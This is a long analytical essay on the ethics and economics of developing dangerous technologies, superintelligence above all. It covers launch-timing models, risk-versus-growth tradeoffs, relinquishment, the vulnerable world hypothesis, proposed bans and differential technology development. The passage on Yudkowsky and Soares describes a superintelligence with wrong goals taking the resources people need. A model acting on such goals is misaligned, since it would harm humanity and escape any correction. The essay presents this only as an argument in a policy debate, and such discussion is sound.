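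Giving priority to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if it goes wrong, and many of them would die before the technology became safer. Bostrom adds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. But this argument assumes that the new medicine would reach the poor. Bostrom leaves aside how the benefits of superintelligence would be divided between countries. If the poor had to wait decades for treatment, they would have less reason to favour an early launch.

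The best date also depends on who counts as badly off. On one view, a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. The young would then have the most to lose, and the best date would be much later. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem unattractive in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

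### Hurrying first and pausing later

Developers could reach the capability quickly and then pause before putting it into wide use, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that safety research would advance fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could test the real system and use it to help them. He assumes this research would progress very rapidly for weeks or months, fast for about a year, and more slowly after that. Under these assumptions, the best policy in many of his scenarios is a pause of a few months to a few years, sometimes preceded by faster development.

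This advice assumes that early safety research is much less productive than late research, and that developers can stop once they have the system. The racing companies described in the previous section have leads of only a few months, so they might not be able to stop for long. If they rushed to build the system and then failed to pause, they would have lost the time for early safety research and gained nothing in return.

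Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government ban might drive research into secret or military programmes, and a strictly enforced international ban might become permanent. A pause could also allow better chips to accumulate, making progress dangerously sudden when it resumed. He gives these as possibilities without estimating how likely they are, and concludes that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

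### Economic growth as a reason to accept risk

Superintelligence could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction this would justify. In his first model, using AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing a year of life is therefore as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so the model implies that people should use the AI.

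As people grow richer, life becomes more valuable to them compared with further consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the cost then equals the gain. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

- If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (logarithmic utility), people should continue for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.
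- If well-being has an upper limit, as many economists assume, people should stop much sooner. With a standard value for the curvature of utility (γ = 2), they stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost starts at 12% of consumption, and people should not use the AI at all under either assumption.

Jones then considers a single decision with a one-time risk of extinction. If AI succeeds, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, and the death rate may also halve, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. Its last column assumes that AI immediately makes consumption infinite but does not lengthen life.

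| Curvature of utility (γ) | Fast growth only | Fast growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If well-being has an upper limit, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more consumption. Doubling lifespans justifies a much larger risk, because extra years of life and the risk of death are measured in the same units. The moral case for superintelligence therefore depends mainly on its medical benefits. On these assumptions, someone who expects AI to bring wealth but no great increase in lifespan should accept a risk of only a few percent.

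In this model, the effect of putting more weight on the distant future depends on whether AI lengthens life. If it does not, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, as readers of *Astronomical Waste* would expect. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation also lives longer.

Jones's model allows only a choice between now and never, which is why its result seems to contradict Bostrom's conclusion that safety should come first. If people can wait, future generations can have the longer lives without the gamble. Jones accepts that delay may be best while the risk can still be reduced. *The AI Dilemma*, an online summary and extension of the paper, includes an August 2025 correction stating that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

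### Whether stagnation is safe

These models compare a dangerous technology with a world that carries on much as before. But the world already contains nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens, so a world without the new technology still has a background risk (the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from causes the technology might remove). Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that permanent stagnation could therefore make a catastrophe certain. They imagine the world returning to its condition in 1924. It would be safer at first, but the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century would then happen again. If this cycle repeated often enough, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

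A constant yearly risk of extinction, however small, adds up to near certainty over a long enough time, so humanity can survive indefinitely only if the risk eventually falls towards zero. Suppose that the risk today is 0.1% a year, and that growth would raise it to 0.5% a year for a century before new technology brought it close to zero. The chance of surviving that century is e^(−0.5), or 61%. If faster growth shortened the dangerous period to 50 years, the chance would be 78%. If growth stopped today and the risk stayed at 0.1% a year, the chance of survival would take 500 years to fall to 61%, but it would then keep falling.

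The result depends on how dangerous the transition is. A participant in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that stagnation may be better if risk is low now and growth would raise it to a very high peak before it falls. A century at 5% annual risk would leave less than a 1% chance of survival, while stagnation at 0.1% a year would take about 5,000 years to reduce the chance of survival that far. Stagnation could also be temporary. A 50-year pause at 0.1% a year would add only about 5% to the risk of catastrophe, which might be worthwhile if it made the peak much lower.

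Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the risk might eventually fall because people value extra consumption less and their lives more as they become richer, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last, spending on safety may grow fast enough that the total risk rises and then falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economic term for something that rises and then falls as a society grows richer. Faster growth would make people rich enough to pay for that safety sooner.

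This argument assumes that governments respond sensibly to the danger. A comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of an earlier version of the argument, points out that states may spend on dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent a society from reaching the safer part of the curve. The race between AI companies may be an example of such a failure to coordinate.

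The argument for speed also applies mainly to state risk, the danger of living with technologies that already exist, rather than to transition risk, the danger of developing new ones. If every new invention has a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe, making the same inventions in half the time leaves the total risk unchanged, and the safest course is to stop inventing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that acceleration can raise or lower transition risk, depending on the details. The danger in Bostrom's launch model is a transition risk, so a general case for growth does not show that anyone should hurry to build superintelligence.

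In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a good argument against permanently stopping all technology, but a much weaker one against slowing a single dangerous technology while medicine and other protective research continue. In the 2024 version, they say that their main result applies only when all technologies speed up together, and that it is not an argument against regulating risky ones.

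### Descendants, humanity and consent

Bostrom considers whether most people's concern for others would change the best launch date. An old person may want a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, while a young person may want an earlier one for the sake of a parent, so he thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. This is reasonable when everyone concerned is alive today. But couples who hope to have children, and anyone who wants humanity to continue, have a reason for caution that isn't offset by other people's wish to save a parent.

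One of the mathematician Olle Häggström's main objections in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom's analysis leaves out concern for future generations, which Häggström himself holds. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the gambles that are optimal in the models. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, would find the question absurd and would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%. He accuses Bostrom of giving himself "a kind of deniability clause", because Bostrom can defend a reckless conclusion by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

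Bostrom made a similar defence in replies to other critics online. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct and does not endorse it all things considered. But he said it might be one part of a better, more complex view, and he thinks it helps to study complicated ethics one part at a time. He added that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit living citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever exist. A critic answered that giving future people less weight is very different from not caring about human extinction.

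The surgery analogy works only if we consider just the people alive now. Bostrom states that limit in both the title and the conclusion of the paper, and studying one moral view at a time is normal in philosophy. Each living person will die without new medicine, as the heart patient will without the operation, but humanity is not dying in the same way, because new generations replace the old. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would compare an early launch to a risky operation on a patient in fairly good health.

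Another objection concerns how the models count deaths. In a footnote, Bostrom lets the risk stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill, so the simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. A reader argued that most people would find the certain deaths horrifying, and that the gamble is even worse because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of people. Jones concedes that many would disagree and might want lower limits on risk.

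Bostrom replied that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. This is plausible, but it implies that the morality of a launch depends on more than expected years of life. A company that launches a system with a 30% risk of killing everyone does more than allow technology to advance, because it exposes people to a danger they did not choose.

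The models also treat death as the worst possible result. Some readers objected that a superintelligence serving a few powerful people might leave everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than dying. Bostrom points out that the models also err in the other direction, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. Nobody can say which omission matters more, but adding outcomes worse than death would lower the acceptable risk, possibly by a great deal.

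Finally, a surgeon needs the patient's consent even if the operation is clearly in the patient's interest. Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Even with that majority, some people would face a danger they had voted against. Bostrom himself concludes that the old and the sick should usually want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, so whichever group won the vote would be choosing a risk for the other.

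## The view that some technologies should not be developed

Opponents of the most dangerous technologies think some inventions would put humanity's survival at risk, and that nobody is entitled to take that risk for greater wealth or longer lives. They often start from the fact that even a vote of everyone alive would leave out future generations, who cannot agree to a risk or complain about it afterwards. Few of these opponents are against technology in general.

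### Hans Jonas and the people who cannot consent

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave this view its best-known defence. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that older moral rules, such as loving one's neighbour, were made for people who lived at the same time and could see most effects of their actions. Farmers and sailors seemed unable to do lasting harm to the land or sea, so philosophers saw no need for a morality of nature.

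The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, add up over generations and often cannot be undone. People's power to act has outgrown their ability to predict the results. Jonas concluded that ignorance of the consequences, once an excuse, is now a reason for restraint.

Hans Jonas proposed that people should act only in ways "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Immanuel Kant had tested principles by asking whether a person could consistently want everyone to follow them. Jonas pointed out that this test does not forbid human extinction, because a generation could choose to enjoy itself and leave no successors without contradicting itself. He thought the duty to keep humanity in existence needed a metaphysical basis, and he addressed it to governments more than to individuals. But governments answer to living voters, and Jonas wrote that "the non-existent has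 no lobby, and the unborn are powerless".

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Jonas added the rule that if a powerful technology might do great good or great harm, the worse forecast deserves more weight. Evolution works in small steps and can survive its mistakes, but a large technological project may leave no chance to correct one. Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith* quotes the principle behind the rule, that people may never make humanity's existence or essence "a stake in the hazards of action". Jonas also recommended a "heuristics of fear", in which people imagine what they could lose in order to recognise what they need to protect.

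Jonas allowed some gambling with other people's interests. He thought a leader may risk a nation's future to save it from destruction, but not merely to improve it. Nobody, however, may gamble with humanity as a whole. On this view, Bostrom's surgery analogy fails whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 97%. In 1972 Jonas even doubted that a cure for ageing would be a benefit. He argued that if people stopped dying, they would also have to stop having children, and the world would lose newcomers who see it with fresh eyes.

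The rule is hard to apply when refusing a technology is also dangerous. Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of causing extinction but would remove a 3% chance of extinction from pandemics. Humanity's existence is at stake either way, so people have to compare the probabilities after all. The precautionary principle, which owes much to Jonas, faces the same problem. His argument is therefore strongest against technologies that mainly promise comfort, wealth or longer life, and weaker against those that might protect humanity from other dangers.

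### Bill Joy's call for relinquishment

In his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Wired, 2000), Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, named three technologies to give up: genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building with individual atoms and molecules). He worried most about self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an artificial organism or machine that copies itself could spread across the world after a single accident. Joy quoted the engineer Eric Drexler's warning that tough artificial bacteria could reduce the biosphere to dust within days.

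Nuclear weapons required rare materials and large state laboratories, but Joy feared that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies, which companies were developing for profit. He considered escaping into space, but most people would have to stay behind. He also considered Drexler's proposal for a kind of artificial immune system for the planet, but thought it might malfunction and attack the biosphere. He concluded that the only realistic option left was to relinquish the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons.

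Joy admitted that checking compliance would be hard, because the same laboratory can make medicines or weapons. Inspectors would need access on an unprecedented scale, which would weaken privacy and the protection of trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

One reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called the idea unrealistic. The inventor Ray Kurzweil objected that giving up whole fields would lose their benefits and drive the work underground, leaving responsible scientists unable to develop defences. He preferred narrow bans, such as one on machines that can replicate on their own in the natural environment.

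Joy did not want to stop all genetics either, and thought that rice with added vitamin A was probably a good thing. But he never said exactly where to draw the line, which is a serious gap because research on how a virus spreads can help both an attacker and a vaccine designer. He also thought the breakthrough to machines that assemble products molecule by molecule was quite likely by 2020, and it did not happen. The danger may still be real, but a broad ban in 2000 would have held back useful research long before it protected anyone from such machines.

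### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies that bring both benefit and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not drawn a black ball yet to luck. Balls cannot be put back in the urn because humanity has no way to uninvent a technology.

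Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one.

In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard can't persuade other physicists to stop without telling them why, which spreads the secret. If the government closes physics departments, the dismissed physicists wonder why, and some work it out. Scientists abroad discover the secret independently. Once a few cities have been destroyed, governments may try to confiscate all glass and batteries, but some people will have hidden theirs.

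The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

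- States cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing even those crimes that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks no one can reasonably be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

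| Type | How devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People use a technology in good faith, unaware of a fatal risk | A physics experiment turns the Earth into "strange matter" |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike would leave the attacker almost unharmed |
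| 2b | Very many people have incentives to do slight damage that adds up | Greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20°C |

A nuclear test in 1954 shows how a type 0 disaster could happen. American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because one form of lithium contributed to the explosion when they had assumed it would not. Nine years earlier, other calculations had shown that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the later calculation.

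Type 1 is hard to prevent by changing people's minds. If one person in a million would use an easy-to-make nuclear weapon, the world contains about 8,000 such people. If the number needed to devastate civilization is between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, then 8,000 people are enough in 98% of cases and 4,000 are enough in 90%. This fits Bostrom's estimate that halving the group would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%.

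### Why refusal needs enforcement

The easy nukes story is weak support for refusing to develop dangerous technologies, since Szilard refuses and the bomb arrives anyway. Refusal works only if everyone able to make the invention also refuses, or if someone can stop those who don't. Bostrom calls general relinquishment "exceedingly unpromising", because inventive activity would have to stop almost everywhere. He does support giving up particular lines of research, such as enriching uranium with lasers, which could make weapons material easier to produce while lowering the price of nuclear energy only slightly.

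Nick Bostrom's general remedies are "preventive policing" and global governance. Police would need to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction, and a global institution would need to stop states from committing or tolerating such acts. In an illustration called the High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious activity, and officers review what it finds. At $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global economic output.

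Bostrom disagrees with Joy's conclusion, arguing that with both of these remedies in place, people could safely go on developing technology even in a vulnerable world. He does not claim that a world with them would be better overall. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never lose power. But he warns that the system would take years to build, and that a new discovery might come with only days of warning.

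*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replies that a global surveillance state would itself be an existential risk. States caused most of the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold of 15%, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of Cambodia's population. The essay also argues that dangerous inventions have antidotes, such as vaccines and protective equipment against engineered diseases, and that a clumsy ban might delay them. The point about states is strong, but the one about antidotes depends on each arriving in time, and Bostrom doubts that nuclear weapons have one at all.

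In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that researchers map possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify the "black balls" Bostrom warns about and not develop them. This would make narrow bans more practical, but attackers could also use the map to find dangerous technologies. Ćirković adds that oppression may create the people Bostrom fears. His example is Ye Wenjie, who in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* invites aliens to invade the Earth after persecution in the Cultural Revolution destroys her faith in humanity. If he is right, intrusive policing could enlarge the group it is meant to stop, though a novel is weak evidence for this.

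### The friendly world alternative

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance remain as limited as they are now. If so, people can pursue science openly and ban only harmful applications, such as leaded petrol.

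Both hypotheses could be true. If new weapons were bound to kill a fifth of humanity but could never end civilization, the world would be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense and friendly in Nielsen's. It would then be reasonable to accept some restrictions on research, but unreasonable to accept restrictions regardless of their drawbacks.

Nielsen believed in a friendly world for most of his life but now has doubts. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium grains. Fire would be unknown there until someone learned enough chemistry to make oxygen and a strong spark. Magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the fire might then spread across the whole planet. He has not checked the details, but the example shows why a long history without disaster is limited evidence of safety, since better understanding allows people to find dangerous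 possibilities they would never find by chance.

Nielsen is very reluctant to accept the surveillance Bostrom describes. He asks whether someone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", a system that detects catastrophic plans while giving strong guarantees of liberty, but he has no design for one. He also says that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several power-oriented people to start what became the leading AI companies, so even an argument for refusal can spread interest in the technology.

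### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against building superintelligence because training does not let developers choose an AI system's goals precisely. A superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would have reason to take the resources people need to live, and the ability to do so. Since nobody would survive to correct the error, the first attempt would have to succeed. On this view, it makes no difference who wins the race, so the claim of strategic necessity fails.

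They want an international treaty to stop the work everywhere. Inspectors would monitor even fairly small collections of advanced chips, governments would stop researchers from publishing ways to make AI more efficient, and states would be prepared to destroy an illegal data centre by force. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so AI would be far easier to control than glass and batteries. But if better methods reduced the computing power required, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller machines, and enforcement would come closer to Bostrom's Panopticon. The threat of force also depends on great confidence in the argument, because a government that put the chance of extinction at 5% might reasonably fear a war with a nuclear power more.

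The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls only for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Scientific consensus on safety would therefore not be enough to end the prohibition if the public remained opposed.

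The statement is short enough for people with very different politics to sign, but it does not specify who would judge whether the conditions had been met. Scientists might never reach a consensus if the decisive experiments required a system close to the prohibited one. An authority that could enforce the ban might also be reluctant to give up that power.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the same institute, instead draws the line at AGI, which Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary* defines as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the best humans. He would prevent this combination but allow systems that are strong in one or two of these respects, which he calls Tool AI. Governments would cap the computing power used to train and run AI, partly through security features in the chips. Developers who combined all three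 properties would be strictly liable for any harm, meaning they would have to pay even if they had not been careless.

Aguirre thinks that tools could transform medicine and science without the danger. The main doubt is how much of the benefit would be lost by building only tools. A research system that keeps stopping for human approval will probably work more slowly, and a one-year delay to a treatment that prevents a tenth of all deaths would lead to about six million deaths. The restriction may also be difficult to enforce, because a company could connect several permitted tools into a system with all three properties. Computing power is easier to measure and cap than autonomy or generality, but it is only a rough substitute for them.

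In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) asks whether general intelligence is worth creating. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years, 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. The animals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to have small bodies and varied diets, and there is no sign that intelligence helped. Among mammals today, species with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction. Klotz argues that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that creates threats to the survival of its own species, and that even AI with the right goals would share this flaw.

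The comparison is weaker than it looks because it sets a whole group of crab species against a single human species. Klotz also acknowledges that long-lived groups are the survivors among many that died out. Humans are not clearly unique either, since Bostrom cites research on other species whose adaptations may have led to their extinction, such as plants that evolved to fertilise themselves. The objection Klotz finds most compelling is that only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid, but he replies that intelligence seems to create dangers faster than it removes them. He argues that AGI's developers should have to show that its risks are manageable, but he does not ask for a prohibition.

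### "Never" and "not until"

Most of these proposals would allow the technology eventually. Keep the Future Human's *The choice before us* calls the inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate", but leaves open going further after strong safety guarantees and a global dialogue. Yudkowsky and Soares also hope that a halt would give people time to find a safe route. Joy comes closer to saying never, since he thought some knowledge is best forgone.

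A temporary ban is much easier to sustain than a permanent one. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone breaks a ban, the ban has a 74% chance of lasting 30 years but only a 5% chance of lasting 300. A permanent ban therefore needs enforcement that keeps improving, while a temporary one has to last only until people are ready for the technology.

But a temporary ban can become permanent if the conditions for lifting it are too demanding. Suppose that other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of destroying civilization, and that only the forbidden technology could remove them. If the conditions have a 2% chance of being met each year, there is about a 5% chance that catastrophe comes first. If they have only a 0.1% chance, the chance of catastrophe coming first is 50%. Anyone who proposes a temporary ban therefore needs to state its conditions and explain how research could meet them.

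Bostrom describes another way a delay can become permanent. He imagines that in 1945 scientists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, though fear of a German bomb might have led them to go ahead. In a note he adds, "And if 10 years, why not permanently." Proof that a test is safe removes only one of the reasons for refusing a weapon that threatens everyone.

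Likewise, someone who fears only that superintelligence would kill people should accept it once that danger is gone, but someone who objects that it would decide humanity's future in place of humans has a reason to refuse even a safe one.

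## The view that order and speed matter more than yes or no

Bostrom conjectures that humanity will eventually attain every important capability. Even if he is right, the order and the dates remain open, and people may not survive a dangerous technology if the protection against it comes too late.

Suppose that a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and a complete protection against it in 30, and that there is a 1% chance of catastrophe in each year between. The chance of a catastrophe during those 20 years is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. It falls to 9.5% if researchers develop the protection ten years sooner or if governments delay the dangerous technology by ten years. But if both technologies arrive ten years later, people are unprotected for the same 20 years and the chance is still 18%. A general slowdown reduces the danger in this example only if work on the protection continues at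 full speed.

Speed also matters because people can watch a technology that spreads slowly and respond to what it does. Engineers added seat belts, crumple zones and airbags over the decades in which cars spread, after studying real accidents. They could not make such improvements in time if a technology did its worst damage the first time anyone used it.

Sandberg imagines two histories in which technologies arrived in a better order. In one, vaccines come before long sea voyages and prevent the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. He sees no strong reason why this could not have happened, since inoculation against smallpox appears in Chinese records from 1549 and may be several centuries older. But early inoculation worked only against smallpox and could start an outbreak. It also would have helped Native Americans only if someone had brought it to them. It might have saved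 a great many people without preventing the epidemics altogether.

In the other history, space rockets come before nuclear weapons, so people might have settled other planets before they could destroy themselves. The interval between the two technologies matters more for this than their order. In our history, a German V-2 rocket reached space in 1944, but the first nuclear explosion came a year later, too soon for anyone to have settled another planet. A longer interval would also have had a drawback, because a country that already had large rockets could have fired its first nuclear weapons across an ocean as soon as it built them.

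### Differential technology development

Differential technology development means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing those that raise it, so that protection arrives first. Sandberg finds a possible forerunner in China's Warring States period, when followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege.

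Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) traces the modern term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Bostrom doubted that governments could stop a commercially valuable technology, but thought they could affect how fast different technologies developed and perhaps in what order. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors as early as possible, and biological weapons as late as possible. He returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

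Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) believed that their paper, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, was the first academic article to set out the idea comprehensively. Bostrom had mostly sorted technologies into dangerous and beneficial ones, whereas the paper concentrates on how technologies affect one another. Sandberg, one of its co-authors, states the principle in his later chapter as "leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". On this version, a technology can be worth speeding up because it reduces the danger of another, even if it has little value by itself.

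The claims became more modest over time. In a 2023 revision, Sandberg and his co-authors called the approach one lens among others and no substitute for broader governance. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), dropped the original name. It argues that the approach requires people to anticipate a technology's effects and influence its timing, and concludes that both are "sometimes viable".

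### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working without a code. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented the locks, that installation lagged for years, and that officers may have set some codes to all zeros. He concludes that safety features often achieve little if engineers add them late, so order matters within a project as well as between technologies.

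Defensive technologies reduce the harm a dangerous technology can do without changing the technology itself. For example, a powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects today's messages and bank accounts, so cryptographers are developing methods that such a computer could not break. The switch to these methods has to start early because an eavesdropper can store messages now and decrypt them later. The mathematician Michele Mosca has shown that if messages must stay secret for x years and the switch takes y years, it has to begin x + y years before the computer exists. A health service that must keep medical records private for 20 years and needs 10 years to replace its systems would have to start 30 years ahead.

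Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings reduce it to 0.8^10, or 11%, of its starting price. The early doublings cost much less because they require fewer panels. If the world starts with one million panels, the first five doublings require 31 million more and cut the price by two-thirds, while the next five require 992 million. A government that buys panels early can therefore make a substitute competitive years sooner, even if its purchases are small compared with the eventual market.

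Substitutes can have dangers of their own. *The low‐carbon risk society* describes twelve risk trade-offs for each of three low-carbon technologies: solar energy, electric cars and energy-efficient renovation. Nielsen counts the replacement of poisonous ammonia in refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a success for the market because it made refrigerators safer for their owners. But the CFCs damaged the ozone layer, and manufacturers had to replace them too.

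### The Collingridge dilemma

People could hardly have steered refrigeration away from CFCs in the 1930s, because nobody knew that CFCs damaged the ozone layer. By the time chemists discovered this in the 1970s, a large industry depended on them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when people do not know its effects, but changing it has become slow and expensive by the time they do. Collingridge's own example was the motor car. A British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from unpaved roads. By the time the effects of exhaust fumes and traffic became clear, people had already built cities around cars.

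The dilemma is a serious problem for differential technology development. This approach works best early, when a small push can change which technology gets ahead, but it relies on knowledge that tends to come late. Steering is still sometimes possible. The table below uses invented numbers for a technology that will eventually do 100 units of harm unless people make the right change to it.

| When people act | Chance of choosing the right change | Cost of the change | Expected gain |
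|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 30% | 2 | 28 |
| Year 15 | 60% | 20 | 40 |
| Year 30 | 95% | 90 | 5 |

The best time to act here is in the middle. If designers had made the technology easier to alter, so that a change in year 30 cost only 30, acting then would gain 65 and waiting would be best. Collingridge similarly argued that because people will often be wrong about a new technology, they should prefer technologies that let them discover mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply.

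Sometimes people can recognise a danger early because it follows from a technology's defining feature. Long before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than a chemical one, because nuclear reactions release much more energy. Likewise, research that makes a virus more transmissible is plainly risky before it starts.

People can also act late if they have a substitute for a harmful technology. Sandberg and his co-authors found that differential development may still help when the technology is already widespread. Fossil fuels were deeply entrenched, but cheaper solar panels made it less costly to give them up.

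A third possibility is to study a technology's effects during its development. In a chapter for the OECD, Winickoff and Pfotenhauer recommend letting the public help set research agendas, trying technologies out in test beds, and building social values into designs and standards. A test bed could show how pedestrians behave around driverless buses. It would be little use for an organism that can copy itself, because the organism might escape during the trial and cause the disaster being tested for.

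### When forecasts are wrong

Even experts with a strong reason to look for danger can miss it. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to help design stealth bombers.

Technologies are harder to classify than the usual summary of the approach, favouring defence over offence, suggests. Nielsen's examples include the missile shield that President Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s. A shield seems purely defensive, but a country that had one could strike first without fearing retaliation, and a rival might attack before the shield was ready. Similarly, some people see geoengineering as protection against climate change, while Bostrom has warned against forms that would let individuals alter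 the climate by themselves.

In 2002 Bostrom argued that superintelligence should come early, because it could help people manage other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen replies that it would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, and he suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential development. He suggests that opinions changed partly because people heard more about nanotechnology in 2002 and hear more about AI now. But he has come to think it at least plausible that protection against other technologies will require superintelligence.

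A funder who misjudges a technology lengthens the dangerous period. If a good choice shortens the period by one year and a bad one lengthens it by one year, the funder has to be right more than half the time to do good on average. If a bad choice lengthens it by three years, that threshold rises to three-quarters. Nielsen therefore wants people with different backgrounds to judge such projects independently and keep reviewing their judgements.

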